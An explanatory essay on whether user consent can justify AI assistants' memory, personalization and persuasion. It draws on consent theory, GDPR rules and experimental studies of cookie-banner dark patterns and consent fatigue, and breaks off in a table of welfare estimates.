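# Can user consent govern AI memory, personalization and persuasion?

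## What consent does and when it is valid

Consent is a person's permission for something that would otherwise wrong them or break the law. Patients give it before surgery, volunteers give it before drug trials, and most internet users face requests for it every day. Companies that run AI assistants also appeal to consent to justify three practices. AI memory means keeping information about a user from one conversation and using it in later ones. Personalization means adapting an AI system's output to information the system has or infers about the user. Persuasion means trying to change what a person believes, wants or does by communicating with them.

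In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a user opens an assistant to ask about a recipe and first sees a new screen. It has a two-line notice that the assistant can now remember things between conversations and so give more helpful answers. The user taps the one large button, "Continue". Over the following months, the assistant stores the user's nut allergy, salary and diagnosis, along with many details of a sister's divorce. It uses the allergy to suggest suitable restaurants, and it also learns which kinds of argument the user tends to give in to.

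It is unclear what the user's tap permitted. It may have covered only the storing of facts, or tailored restaurant tips as well, or nothing at all. The company might read it as permission to train new models on the conversations or to choose advertisements.

### Permission and its look-alikes

Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act rightful, a power some philosophers call its moral "magic." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, one party consents to another's doing something to them under a certain description. For example, a man who consents to a doctor's touching his testicles as part of a cancer exam has not consented to the same touch for some other purpose.

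Wanting something is different from permitting it. A friend who takes a bicycle without asking does wrong even if the owner would gladly have lent it. Similarly, a user who would enjoy an assistant with a memory has not thereby permitted anyone to keep records. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their standard work on medical consent, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp (1986) argue that a person who authorizes something takes responsibility for it and gives someone else the authority to do it, and must understand and intend both. Someone who taps "Continue" out of habit, just to get past a screen, appears to give permission but intends neither.

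Acquiescence is harder to spot. Faden and Beauchamp describe a patient, John, who goes along with a treatment plan because the doctor has ordered it. He agrees in a sense, but he does not exercise any authority of his own. They compare him to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal without giving permission for it.

Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, users form a contract with the company when they confirm that they accept the terms "or when you otherwise use the Services". That may well be enough for a contract, but it is poor evidence that a user authorized any particular use of personal information, since a person can form the contract without thinking about personal information at all.

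### Competence, information, voluntariness

Writers on medical consent usually list five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself. Faden and Beauchamp think there may be more agreement on this list than on anything else in the field, but they reject it as a definition. They argue that it grew out of malpractice law and so gives too much weight to what doctors disclose. A physician who already knows all about a procedure can give informed consent to it without any explanation. Under their own definition, a person gives informed consent by intentionally authorizing someone to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. They require only substantial understanding and freedom because requiring full understanding and complete freedom would make consent impossible to obtain. By this definition, users don't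 need to know how a language model works to consent to an assistant's memory.

Competence is the ability to perform a task, which for consent means making a decision. It varies with the task and over time. Someone with bipolar disorder may be unable to decide about treatment during an acute manic phase but able to do so a month later. Ability comes in degrees, but institutions need a yes-or-no answer, so they set a threshold and treat everyone above it as competent. A nine-year-old who willingly taps "Continue" is still not competent to consent.

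Writers on consent disagree about whether the information condition requires people to understand what they are told. Patients in placebo-controlled trials often fail to grasp that they might not receive the drug under test, even after someone has told them in plain language. Many authors conclude that their consent is defective. Others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, hold that a fair opportunity to understand is enough, so the researcher has done nothing wrong if the explanation was simple and the patient ignored it. This second view suits companies, because very large numbers of their users ignore explanations. Its weakness is that a doctor who discovers that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk should try to explain again, even if the first explanation was excellent. A company whose own research shows that most users are mistaken about what its assistant stores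 is in the same position, and can no longer defend itself by saying that the information was there to read. In the invented case the information was not there, because two lines about helpful answers would leave even an attentive reader ignorant of what is stored.

Consent is most clearly involuntary under coercion, which philosophers usually define as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than they are, or should be, unless they consent. It is less certain whether hard circumstances alone make consent involuntary. Some bioethicists think they do when a poor patient can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial, because the patient has no decent alternative. But a rich patient who must take a nasty drug or die has no decent alternative either, and nobody thinks the doctor should withhold the drug. One possible test is whether the offer itself unfairly removes options that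 the person had before. Consent can also fail without a threat. In an example from the European Commission's guidance to companies, an online film service asks customers for their sexual orientation or political beliefs along with the data it needs, and customers may suppose that they must agree to get their films. This false impression about the consequences of refusing is enough to make their consent invalid.

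Being well informed does not guarantee that a person can choose freely. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue that the smiles and attentive gaze of social robots trigger instincts that may leave people unable to make a meaningful decision "no matter how informed they are". They think a robot's physical presence provokes stronger reactions than an agent on a screen, so their argument applies less strongly to chat assistants. It still gives a reason to check separately whether users understand what they are consenting to and whether they can choose freely.

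### What a consent covers, and how it ends

The scope of consent is the set of acts and purposes it covers. People can consent broadly, by setting general guidelines for what someone else may do, or narrowly, to a single procedure. Bioethicists usually disapprove of consent to whatever the doctor thinks best, but no consent can specify every detail. Since 2018, United States rules have let people who give blood for one study agree in advance to its use in later, unspecified studies. Consent can therefore be broad and still valid, but the understanding condition becomes harder to meet because the person has to grasp how much is left open.

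Whether consent can be withdrawn depends on the setting. Someone who has signed a contract to sell a car cannot take it back because they changed their mind. But a patient can stop an invasive treatment, and a research subject can leave a trial, even after agreeing to it. Consent in medicine therefore gives people continuing control. An assistant's memory is more like the medical case than the car sale, because the company keeps collecting and using information for as long as the permission lasts, and much of that information does not exist yet when the user agrees.

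### The legal version

Under Article 4(11) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, a person's agreement to the processing of their personal data counts as consent only if it is "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". The person must also express it through a statement or a clear affirmative act.

Article 7 of the GDPR, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), sets further conditions. A company that relies on consent must be able to show that the person consented. If a written request also deals with other matters, the consent question must be clearly distinguishable from them. People may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. Anyone judging whether consent was free must take "utmost account" of whether the company made a service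 conditional on consent to the use of data that the service does not need.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on how to apply the regulation, applies these rules to examples in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). A photo-editing app does not obtain free consent if it will not run unless users share their location for advertising. (Letting users pay instead of consenting raises further difficulties.) A cable network that has consent to use viewing habits for film suggestions needs new consent before it lets other firms use them to target advertisements. A ticket seller breaks Article 7 if it collects consent with one click but accepts withdrawals only by telephone during office hours. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, but the company must stop processing the data, and must delete them unless it has another legal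 ground for keeping them.

A tap on "Continue" is a deliberate motion and could count as consent, since the EDPB accepts even a swipe or a turn of the phone if clear information shows that the motion means agreement to a specific request. But the EDPB rejects actions that are hard to tell apart from ordinary use, and people usually press "Continue" just to move on. Nor can the same motion both accept general terms and give consent. The screen would have to state what data the assistant will keep and for what purpose, name the company responsible, mention the right to withdraw, and offer a way to decline. "More helpful answers" would probably be too vague a purpose, since the EDPB's guidelines cite "improving users' experience" as an example of one that usually is. The diagnosis requires more because health data fall into a special category. Where no other exception applies, a company needs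 explicit consent to use such data, meaning an express statement of agreement.

The company may not need consent for the rest, however. Consent is one of six legal bases for processing personal data under the GDPR. Another is contract, which covers what a company strictly needs to deliver what the customer ordered, such as an address for a parcel. A third is legitimate interests, which allows processing for a company's own purposes unless the person's interests or rights outweigh them. A company can use different bases for different purposes. According to Chiara (2025), OpenAI named legitimate interests as its basis for training models on personal data and gave users a way to opt out. It chose consent for advertisements in ChatGPT in the EU. Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules* reports a June 2026 policy update under which only users who have explicitly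 opted in will see the ads. If the company in the invented case relies on legitimate interests, the tap on "Continue" has no legal effect as consent, and the screen is only a notice.

The EU may soon make it easier for companies to process personal data for AI without consent. On 21 October 2026 its member states agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that a new article would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. Companies already train models on this basis, though its legality is disputed, and the article would settle the dispute in their favour. The word "operation" could matter more for memory and personalization, because these happen while people use a system. The article is not yet law, and White reports in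 *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position, which Cornelißen expects in February 2027.

American practice developed around a looser model called notice and choice. A company publishes a privacy policy, and anyone who keeps using the service is treated as having chosen to accept it. Regulators can act against a company that breaks its published promises, and some states, such as California, give residents the right to opt out of particular uses. But the basic model leaves it to users to read the terms and refuse them. This fits ordinary commercial law, under which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sellers mostly have no duty to disclose everything relevant or to check that the buyer has understood it. Notice and choice often gets users to accept terms without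 establishing that they consented to anything under the conditions above.

### When law and morality come apart

Consent can be legally valid but carry little moral weight. Faden and Beauchamp cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the disclosure, even if the actual patient did not. Even a patient who was told nothing could count as consenting if a reasonable person would have agreed when informed.

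Their example of the reverse is a nineteen-year-old, Carol, whose twin sister urgently needs a kidney after a car accident. Carol has expected such a moment for years, and after long discussions with the transplant team and friends, she agrees to donate. In her state the legal age for consent to surgery is twenty-one, and her parents, who were in Nepal at the time, sue the hospital. Carol authorized the operation about as fully as anyone could, but she was too young for this to count as legal consent.

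Faden and Beauchamp conclude that "informed consent" can mean either an autonomous authorization or a consent that satisfies an institution's rules, and that we should judge the second by the first. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it produces more real authorizations, rejects fewer of them on technicalities, and accepts fewer consents that don't authorize anything. By that measure, the GDPR's definition of consent is a serious attempt, and notice and choice is a weak one. Satisfying either one doesn't show that a given user authorized anything by tapping a button.

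### The argument from consent

A company that defends memory, personalization or persuasion by pointing to its users' agreement relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The user understood what the practice involves.
2. The user chose it freely.
3. The practice stays within what the user agreed to.
4. The practice overrides no one else's claims.

Therefore the user has authorized the practice.

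The argument assumes the user is competent, and all four premises must be true for it to work. The fourth is easy to overlook. Consent permits only what is done to the person who gives it, so the user in the invented case can let the company keep the user's own salary on file but cannot waive whatever claim the sister has over the story of her divorce. If a premise fails, the user's agreement does not justify the practice, but something else may, as legitimate interests are meant to do in European law.

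Even when consent is valid, the EDPB says a company must still meet its other duties, including treating people fairly and collecting no more data than the purpose requires. A company may also be at fault for offering a bad deal, even if the user agreed to it.

In medicine, how much understanding and freedom the first two premises demand depends on the intervention. A nurse drawing blood needs little more than for the patient to hold out an arm, while a surgeon needs a long conversation and a signature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case for robust consent grows with the risk and impact of an intervention, with how private and how controversial it is, and with how "conflicted and unsupervised" the practitioner is. By these criteria, an assistant that remembers a nut allergy should need consent almost as simple as that for a blood draw. Remembering a diagnosis should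 require considerably more robust consent, especially if the company that stores it also has something to sell.

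## Dark patterns: when the design of a cookie banner makes the choice

A tap on a button is good evidence of consent only if the person's own wishes led them to tap it. Cookie banners are the best place to test this, because researchers have varied their design in controlled experiments and measured how people's answers changed.

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies keep a user logged in or save the contents of a shopping basket. Others let advertising companies recognize the same person on many different sites and build a profile of them. Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, as amended in 2009, a site needs the visitor's consent before it stores any cookie that is not strictly necessary for its service. The GDPR raised the standard for that consent in May 2018. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz et al., 2019) reports that the share of popular European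 websites with a cookie notice rose from 46 percent that January to 62 percent after the law took effect. A publisher that depends on targeted advertising therefore has to ask visitors for consent, and it designs the banner that asks for it even though it profits when they agree.

### Four ways to tilt a banner

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people toward a choice they might not otherwise make, usually one that suits the company. *Cookie disclaimers* (Berens, Bohlender and colleagues, 2024) defines dark patterns by the designer's intent, so a design can count as one whether or not it works.

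Most dark patterns in cookie banners fall into four types. Obstruction makes refusing harder than accepting, typically by putting "Accept all" on the first screen and the refusal behind "Customize my choices". Preselection sets boxes or switches to "yes" in advance, so anyone who submits the form without reading it agrees to everything. Visual emphasis gives the accept button a solid colour and makes the alternative a pale outline or a text link. Loaded wording describes the benefits of accepting and omits the drawbacks. Many banners combine several of these.

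A nudge is any arrangement of options that makes one choice more likely, including arrangements meant to help people stop smoking or save water. A dark pattern is a nudge that works against the interests or wishes of the person choosing. It can use the same mechanism as a helpful nudge. Some researchers have swapped the colours of a banner so that the refusal stands out, which they call a "bright pattern".

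Honest advice differs from a dark pattern because the adviser gives a reason that the listener can weigh and reject. A newspaper that wrote "advertising pays our reporters, so please accept" above equally prominent accept and reject buttons would be arguing for its own interest, but openly. A pre-ticked box comes with no reason, and it works best on people who do not notice it.

### Which designs changed people's answers

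In the largest field study, Utz and colleagues showed different cookie notices to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site between November 2018 and March 2019. Most of the visitors had come from a search engine to read about a product. In the first of three experiments, the researchers moved a plain accept-or-decline notice around the screen. When the notice was at the bottom left, 37 percent of visitors responded to it, compared with only 3 percent when it was a bar along the top.

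The second experiment compared nine notices, some with a single button and others with checkboxes for purposes such as analytics and marketing. Whether the checkboxes started out ticked almost determined the outcome. When every purpose was already ticked, 83.55 percent of 1,380 decisions were to accept everything. When the boxes started out empty, the figure was 0.16 percent of 1,239 decisions, or about two people. The gap was also large beyond the shop. In logs from about 2,000 websites that used notices supplied by the company Cookiebot, the figures were 98.84 percent with all boxes ticked and 5.59 percent with none. In the third experiment, the researchers replaced "uses cookies" with "collects your data" and added or removed a link to the privacy policy. Neither change made much difference.

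For *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024) worked with the CNIL, the French data protection authority, which wanted evidence for its rulings and recommendations. They recruited 3,947 people in France for what looked like market research and asked them to look up product facts in three fictitious online shops. They randomly assigned each person one of six cookie banners for the first two shops. The banners had the same main text and differed only in their buttons. The table gives the share of people who accepted all cookies in the first shop. The others declined or customized their settings.

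| Banner | Accepted all |
|---|---|
| Two identical buttons, "Accept all" and "Decline all" | 83% |
| Decline option only on a second screen | 96% |
| Accept button highlighted | 82% |
| Decline button highlighted | 66% |
| Traffic-light colours and warning symbols | 62% |
| Buttons labelled "Accept to be tracked" and "Continue without being tracked" | 53% |

The banners people had seen earlier continued to affect their choices, at least for a few minutes. In the third shop, everyone saw the banner with two identical buttons. Of the people who had seen only that design, 19 percent declined or customized, compared with 10 percent of those who had twice seen the banner with the hidden decline option and 36 percent of those who had seen the labels about tracking.

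A third experiment varied more features at once. Bouma-Sims, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A US-UK Usability Evaluation of Consent Management Platform Cookie Consent Interface Design*, asked 1,359 people in the two countries to put a product in the basket of a made-up shop. Each person saw one of 14 consent interfaces. The options on the first screen mattered most. People were more likely to accept everything, or to do nothing, when any other choice required opening a second screen. Fewer people accepted everything when a button led to the second screen than when a link did.

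Other features that designers argue about had little effect. Bouma-Sims and colleagues found no significant difference between a panel that blocked the whole page and a banner along the bottom. Definitions of the cookie types did not improve understanding either, and only 10 percent of people opened them when they had to click to see them.

When asked which setting they would prefer, only 21.5 percent of participants wanted all cookies, while 43.6 percent wanted just the strictly necessary ones. If a site sets only necessary cookies for people who make no choice, about half of the participants ended up with the setting they preferred. If it sets all cookies instead, only 41 percent did. The most common mistake was accepting all cookies.

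Across the experiments, preselection and hiding the option to refuse had the strongest effects. Berens and colleagues tested a variant of hiding it in a study of 521 people. The odds of accepting were between 5 and 12 times higher when the option to refuse was a link in the text than when it was a button. Fourteen participants gave answers suggesting that they had seen only one option.

The evidence on colour is less consistent. When Utz and colleagues highlighted a lone "Accept" button in a German study, the share of phone users who pressed it rose from 39 to 51 percent. But Bielova and colleagues, in France, and Berens and colleagues found no significant effect from highlighting "Accept" next to an equally accessible refusal button. The French team suspects that by 2022 people were so used to accepting that colour made little difference, and half of those who accepted said they did so out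 of habit. Another possible explanation is that people shown a lone button can only press it or ignore the notice, so the German result may not show how people choose between two answers. Highlighting the refusal button doubled the rate of declining or customizing in the French study but had no significant effect in the study by Berens and colleagues. However, Berens and colleagues had about 100 people for each visual design, compared with more than 650 in France, and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

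The apparently contradictory results on wording also make sense once the buttons are considered separately from the paragraph above them. Berens and colleagues tested a paragraph that promised a better internet experience and recommended accepting, but it made no measurable difference. Only a third of participants said they had read the explanation. When the researchers changed the refusal button's label from "Reject" to "Only necessary cookies", the odds of accepting fell by more than half. The large effect of the "Accept to be tracked" label in France fits this pattern. People seem to read the buttons and skip the rest, so a company can put complete and accurate information in the paragraph without informing many of them.

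Except for the German field study, these experiments used paid participants, and the French participants could not continue without answering the banner. Acceptance rates on real sites will therefore differ. The differences between banners are more trustworthy because participants were assigned to banners at random.

### How common the designs are, and what regulators have changed

Dark patterns were common in cookie notices when the GDPR was new. In a sample of 1,000 notices from August 2018, Utz and colleagues found that 57 percent steered visitors toward accepting, and that most of the notices offered no option except to confirm.

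The CNIL then punished several companies for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. According to Bielova and colleagues, recent French case law indicates that a banner must let users refuse on its first screen. Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, cite penalties of $170 million for Google and $68 million for Facebook over their consent mechanisms. The debate has since shifted to how the accept and refuse buttons should look. Musset (2026) reports in *Vie privée sur Internet* that in July 2026 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld a model banner that the CNIL had proposed.

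Some websites did make refusal easier. Berens and colleagues found that 39 of 389 popular German sites let visitors refuse cookies with a single click in 2021, and 138 of 376 did in 2022. The timing suggests that legal pressure helped, though a before-and-after count cannot prove it. Of those 138 sites, 73 still used a milder dark pattern, highlighting the accept option.

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (Clarke and Mehrnezhad, 2026) provides the most recent count. In May 2026, the researchers used an automated browser in the UK to visit 3,000 sites and found 1,058 cookie notices. On 33 percent of these, visitors had no direct way to refuse. Another 17 percent let visitors refuse but made the accept button more prominent. Singh and colleagues, who visited 14,000 sites in 2025, report that refusing was harder than accepting on 57 to 63 percent of banners,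 depending on the region. However, their software found no highlighted accept buttons, while Clarke and Mehrnezhad found them on 35 percent of notices that offered a choice. The two teams evidently used very different detection rules, so their percentages are best read as rough estimates. Both still found that a third of banners or more made refusing difficult, eight years after the GDPR took effect.

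A fair layout also doesn't help if the software ignores the answer. Clarke and Mehrnezhad counted the requests that each page sent to known tracking services. Accepting raised the average from 43 requests to 218, while refusing left it at about 44. Refusing therefore has an effect, but on 62 percent of the sites where the browser refused, the page sent more of these requests afterwards than before.

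In October 2026 the CNIL fined two companies of the French retail group Fnac Darty a total of €7 million over their mobile app. According to the CNIL's *Cookies and mobile application*, the app contained a tracker that users had not consented to. The companies used it to collect browsing histories, recommend products and train their recommendation algorithm. *CNIL fines Fnac €7m after its app tracked users who refused consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the app had 37,400 daily users and kept sending data after users refused consent.

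### The layout-reversal test

The experiments suggest that if a trivial change to the layout of any consent screen reverses many people's answers, those answers are weak evidence of what those people want.

The French figures show how the test works. With the decline option on a second screen, 96 percent of people accepted. With the decline option on the first screen and highlighted, 66 percent did. Both banners had the same text and allowed the same choices. Because chance assigned people to the banners, the two groups should have had much the same wishes. The difference of 30 percentage points must then come from the layout, which means that at least 30 people in every 100 would accept on the first banner but not on the second. (The true number may be higher, since some people might switch in the other direction and cancel out others in the totals.)

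A company that used the first banner would record 96 consents from every 100 visitors. At least 30 of those would depend on where the decline button was and how it looked, and the company could not tell which ones. Compared with a banner with two identical buttons, where 83 percent accepted, at least 13 of the 96 would still depend on the decline button being hidden.

We can't tell from this result what the 30 people really want, because their refusals on the second banner depend on the layout just as much as their acceptances on the first. To judge which design comes closer to people's wishes, we need other evidence, and Bielova and colleagues have two kinds.

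In a survey after the shopping task, 31 percent of participants said they were not comfortable sharing their data in any way, and 52 percent said they were comfortable even without knowing what companies would do with it. The researchers inferred that 31 to 48 percent of people would decline or customize if a banner reflected their preferences. Only 17 percent did so when the banner had two identical buttons, and 4 percent did when the decline option was hidden. The three banners that favoured refusal produced rates of 34 to 47 percent.

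Participants' reported satisfaction with their choice was also measured, at 44 percent for the hidden decline option, 54 percent for identical buttons and 64 percent for the labels about tracking. People can say in a survey that they value privacy without giving anything up, and the banners may have influenced their answers. But both measures count against the banner that collected the most consents.

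### Is any design neutral?

A publisher could object that this test would rule out every design, because every design influences choice. One button has to come first, and every checkbox has to start out ticked or empty. Many people also want to accept. On the German site, more visitors accepted than declined when they had two plain buttons, and half of the French participants were comfortable sharing data.

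Some layouts distort answers far more than others, though none is perfectly neutral. A company can make both answers visible and available in one click, and people who want to accept lose almost nothing. In France, 53 percent accepted even when the button told them that they would be tracked. Their agreement is much better evidence of consent than a click on a banner with no visible alternative, because they agreed even though the design discouraged it. The GDPR puts the burden of proof on the company, so doubts about what a click means count against the company.

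The objection is stronger against empty checkboxes. People who do not mind tracking have little reason to tick several boxes for a shop's benefit, so empty checkboxes probably understate how many people are willing to accept cookies, and the German figure of two visitors in 1,239 is not a reliable measure of willingness. But even willing people who leave a box empty have not given permission. People who leave a ticked box alone may not have given it either, but the company uses their data anyway.

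### A preset switch for AI training

AI companies have used similar designs. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, announced new consumer terms under which it would train models on users' chats if they allowed it. Existing users saw a pop-up with a large "Accept" button for the new terms and a smaller switch, already on, that permitted training. A user who pressed "Accept" without touching the switch therefore agreed to both the terms and the training.

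This screen combined preselection with visual emphasis. Users could refuse by turning the switch off without leaving the pop-up, but the German experiment shows how strongly a preset alone can affect people's choices. Under the GDPR, a preset switch does not count as consent, though a company may be able to rely on legitimate interests instead. Anthropic could have applied the layout-reversal test by showing some users the same pop-up with the switch off. The cookie results suggest that far fewer of them would have permitted training. The gap might be smaller than for cookies, because people may pay more attention to a question about their private conversations.

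## Consent fatigue: when people are asked too often

Consent fatigue is a decline in attention to consent requests caused by their number or the effort of answering them. For example, someone who browses the web can meet dozens of cookie banners in a week, each of which takes a few seconds to answer. This fatigue can undermine consent even when every request is fair and uses no dark patterns, because people may become too inattentive to notice what they are permitting.

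Consent fatigue can come from habituation, in which people stop reacting to a repeated signal that has no visible consequences. Clicking "Accept all" clears the banner and shows the article, while whatever advertising companies do with the data happens out of sight. *Consent and Privacy* (Custers, Dechesne and colleagues, 2018) describes consent to data processing as something mundane that people do almost automatically when they download apps. Before the GDPR became law, some critics warned that stricter rules on explicit consent would desensitize people further and so weaken their protection.

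### Four reasons for a careless click

Someone who taps "Accept all" without reading may be tired of banners, indifferent to tracking, or resigned to tracking they dislike because they expect a refusal to change nothing. They may also be busy and sensibly decide that the cookies on a recipe site are not worth ten seconds of thought.

| Why the person clicks | What would change their behaviour | Is the agreement valid? |
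|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Fewer or easier requests | Doubtful, since they may not notice what they permit |
| Indifference | Very little, except that they take the easiest option | Usually, if they know roughly what tracking involves |
| Resignation | Evidence that refusing works | Doubtful, since they see no real alternative |
| Saving effort on small stakes | Higher stakes | Yes for small stakes, but not for large ones they had no reason to expect |

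People who wouldn't mind the terms even if they were fully explained can consent as genuinely as enthusiasts can. People who skip the terms to save effort also know what they are doing, and they accept the risk that the terms contain something mildly annoying. But they haven't agreed to let a company use their visit to work out whether they are ill.

Resignation is harder to judge. According to *The quantified consumer*, Turow and colleagues (2015) named it as one reason people do not follow the norms they profess. A resigned person may already understand the request, so better information about cookies would not help. Some of this pessimism is justified, since many of the sites that Clarke and Mehrnezhad tested tracked visitors no less after they refused. A company has not offered a choice if refusing has no effect, but people who wrongly believe it has no effect agree under a false impression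 of their options.

A company's records show the same click in all four cases, so to tell the explanations apart, researchers have to vary the number of requests or ask people what they thought they were doing.

### Following people around the web

For *Designing Consent* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and Lin built a browser extension, Cookie Manager, that showed its own consent banner on the sites a person visited. If a site already had a banner, the extension replaced it and passed the person's answer on to the site where it could. The 563 participants were American adults who used Chrome and were paid $7.50. They first visited 20 sites that the researchers had picked, ranging from Facebook and Amazon to obscure shops. Then they browsed as usual for a week while the extension continued to show banners at new sites.

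At each new site, the extension chose one of six banners at random. The neutral banner showed settings, "accept all" and "reject all" in the same style. Two banners hid either the reject or the accept option behind the settings button. Two more put either "accept" or "reject" at the top, and the last put "accept" at the top and greyed out the other buttons.

When they saw the neutral banner, people accepted everything on 65 percent of the assigned sites and 61 percent of the sites they visited on their own. Hiding the reject option cut refusals by 17.8 percentage points on the assigned sites, from 24 percent to about 6. In ordinary browsing it cut them by 9.4 points, from 14 percent to about 5. (The paper's introduction gives these figures as percentages, which makes the effect look much smaller than it was. About three-quarters of refusals disappeared on the assigned sites and two-thirds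 in ordinary browsing.)

Button colour had little effect on acceptance, as in the French and German experiments on highlighted accept buttons. Moving "accept" to the top raised acceptance by 3.8 percentage points in ordinary browsing, and also greying out the other buttons did not raise it further.

The banner that hid "accept" is better evidence of how much attention people were paying. It lowered acceptance by 43 points in ordinary browsing, and few of the people who would otherwise have accepted looked for the option in the settings. Refusals rose by only 9 points, while the share who closed the banner without choosing rose by 30. Many people seem to have cared more about getting rid of the banner than about accepting or refusing, though the reason could be fatigue, indifference or a sensible use of time.

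Other results suggest that people were exercising some judgement. They accepted cookies less often on adult, political and government sites than in online shops, and more often on sites they normally visited. When asked why they had accepted all cookies, 38.6 percent named trust in the site, 17.6 percent wanted it to work properly, and 21.9 percent said accepting was easier. Fewer than 4 percent of participants said they were unsure what cookies do. People too tired to care would not have distinguished between sites this way, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation.

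### Closing the banner

In ordinary browsing, people closed 22 percent of neutral banners with the "X" in the corner, compared with 8 percent on the assigned sites. When Farronato and colleagues asked participants what clicking the "X" did, 52.2 percent thought it rejected cookies, 21.7 percent thought it accepted them, and the rest were uncertain. Most American sites collect data unless the visitor objects, so people who closed a banner to refuse usually had their data collected anyway.

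The researchers then reclassified each case where someone closed the banner, according to what that person believed closing it meant. They estimate that people intended to refuse in about 30 percent of cases, both on the assigned sites and in their own browsing. That is about twice the share who pressed "reject" on a neutral banner in ordinary browsing. Some people who look tired or indifferent in a company's records were therefore trying to refuse and failed.

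### What the seconds cost

People spent an average of 7.34 seconds on a neutral banner in ordinary browsing, and opening the settings took about four seconds more. They visited about 53 different sites a week. If every site showed a banner, 7.34 seconds on each would add up to about six and a half minutes a week. At $36 an hour, the average American wage at the time, that would cost just under $4. This estimate is high for most people, since many sites have no banner and others remember an earlier answer.

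At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, a person can read about 30 words in 7.34 seconds, or two short sentences. If each site's privacy policy were 2,500 words long, it would take ten minutes to read, and reading the policies of all 53 sites would take almost nine hours and cost about $318 at the same wage. With policies half as long, it would still take more than four hours. Many of the same sites would come up again the next week, but policies change, and the advertising companies behind each site have their own policies.

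Skipping privacy notices is sensible even for people who aren't tired of them, but the American model of notice and choice depends on people reading them. Corren, a legal scholar, calls the work this requires of individuals the "consent burden". Regulators routinely estimate what a new rule will cost companies, and Corren wants them to also count the work it creates for the people who must read and decide.

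The burden grows easily because a company pays almost nothing to add one more pop-up, while millions of visitors each lose a few seconds. Brennan-Marquez and Maher (2025) group such requests with push notifications, surveys and revised terms of service. Their suggested remedies include making it more expensive to ask, reducing what the asker gains, and making requests easier to avoid.

### More banners, same answers

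If fatigue builds up with each request, people who see more banners should answer them differently. Farronato and colleagues tested this during the week of ordinary browsing by randomly assigning participants to see a banner at most once every 10 minutes or once every 60 minutes. The 10-minute group saw banners on 53 percent of the sites they visited, and the 60-minute group on 30 percent. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) report in *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, an earlier draft of the paper, that the more frequent schedule produced 76 percent more pop-ups.

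The two groups accepted, rejected and closed banners at rates that differed by less than one percentage point. This is the best experimental evidence against the common view that every extra banner makes people less careful.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The margin of error allows for a rise in closings of almost 6 percentage points, which would be large given that people close only about 22 percent of neutral banners to begin with. Participants had also just answered about 20 banners in quick succession on the assigned sites, on top of any they had seen before the study, and people already used to banners may not react to a few more. The researchers note that comparing 30 percent with 100 percent of sites might have produced a different result.

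Closings did become more common over the week, by about 2 points a day. When the researchers compared each person only with their own earlier behaviour, closings rose by 2.3 points for every ten more sites they visited. This pattern fits habituation, but time in the study was not randomly assigned, so other causes are possible. The researchers think participants were probably losing interest in the study itself.

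Other experiments also leave the question open. Papenmeier, Halama and Reichert (2025), in *Accepting cookies*, found that banner design strongly affected people's answers, both to a single banner and to banners on twelve websites. Repetition evidently did not lead people to give the same answer whatever the layout. Many people in the French experiment also said they accepted out of habit. The evidence as a whole makes it likely that many people answer banners automatically, but it does not show how many requests produce the habit or whether people would lose it if requests became rare.

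### Why one choice beat every banner

Farronato and colleagues also estimated which way of asking would leave people best off. Their model gives each person a value for accepting cookies, sets the value of refusing to zero, and subtracts a penalty for opening the settings. People pick higher-value options more often. The probability of choosing an option is e raised to its value, divided by the sum of e raised to each option's value.

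Users in the data fell into three groups. "Acceptors" (45 percent) put a high value on accepting (2.66), "rejectors" (18 percent) strongly disliked it (−4.96), and "discerners" (37 percent) valued it moderately (1.21) and were more willing to vary their settings.

In the model, a discerner who can only accept or refuse accepts with probability e^1.21 / (e^1.21 + 1), or 77 percent, and refuses with probability 23 percent. Opening the settings carries a penalty of 1.66 for this group, so hiding the reject button there cuts the probability of refusing to about 5 percent, even though the person's opinion of tracking has not changed.

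The researchers then had simulated people choose according to their beliefs, and scored each result by what the website actually did. A rejector who closes a banner believing that this refuses cookies therefore loses if the site still tracks them. The researchers converted these scores into money using the price of a click. Opening the settings takes 4.07 extra seconds, which comes to about $2.50 a week over 53 sites for someone who earns $42 an hour. The table shows the results in dollars per person per week.

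| Way of asking | Average | Acceptors | Rejectors | Discerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject option hidden, closing means accepting (common in the US) | 2.03 | 2.69 | −2.63 | 3.43 |
| Neutral banner, closing means refusing (the European norm) | 2.58 | 2.66 | 0.91 | 3.28 |
| Neutral banner, closing means accepting | 2.65 | 2.92 | −0.12 | 3.63 |
| The same, and people know what closing does | 2.89 | 3.10 | 0.60 | 3.73 |
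| One choice in the browser for all sites | 6.63 | 6.94 | 5.03 | 7.01 |

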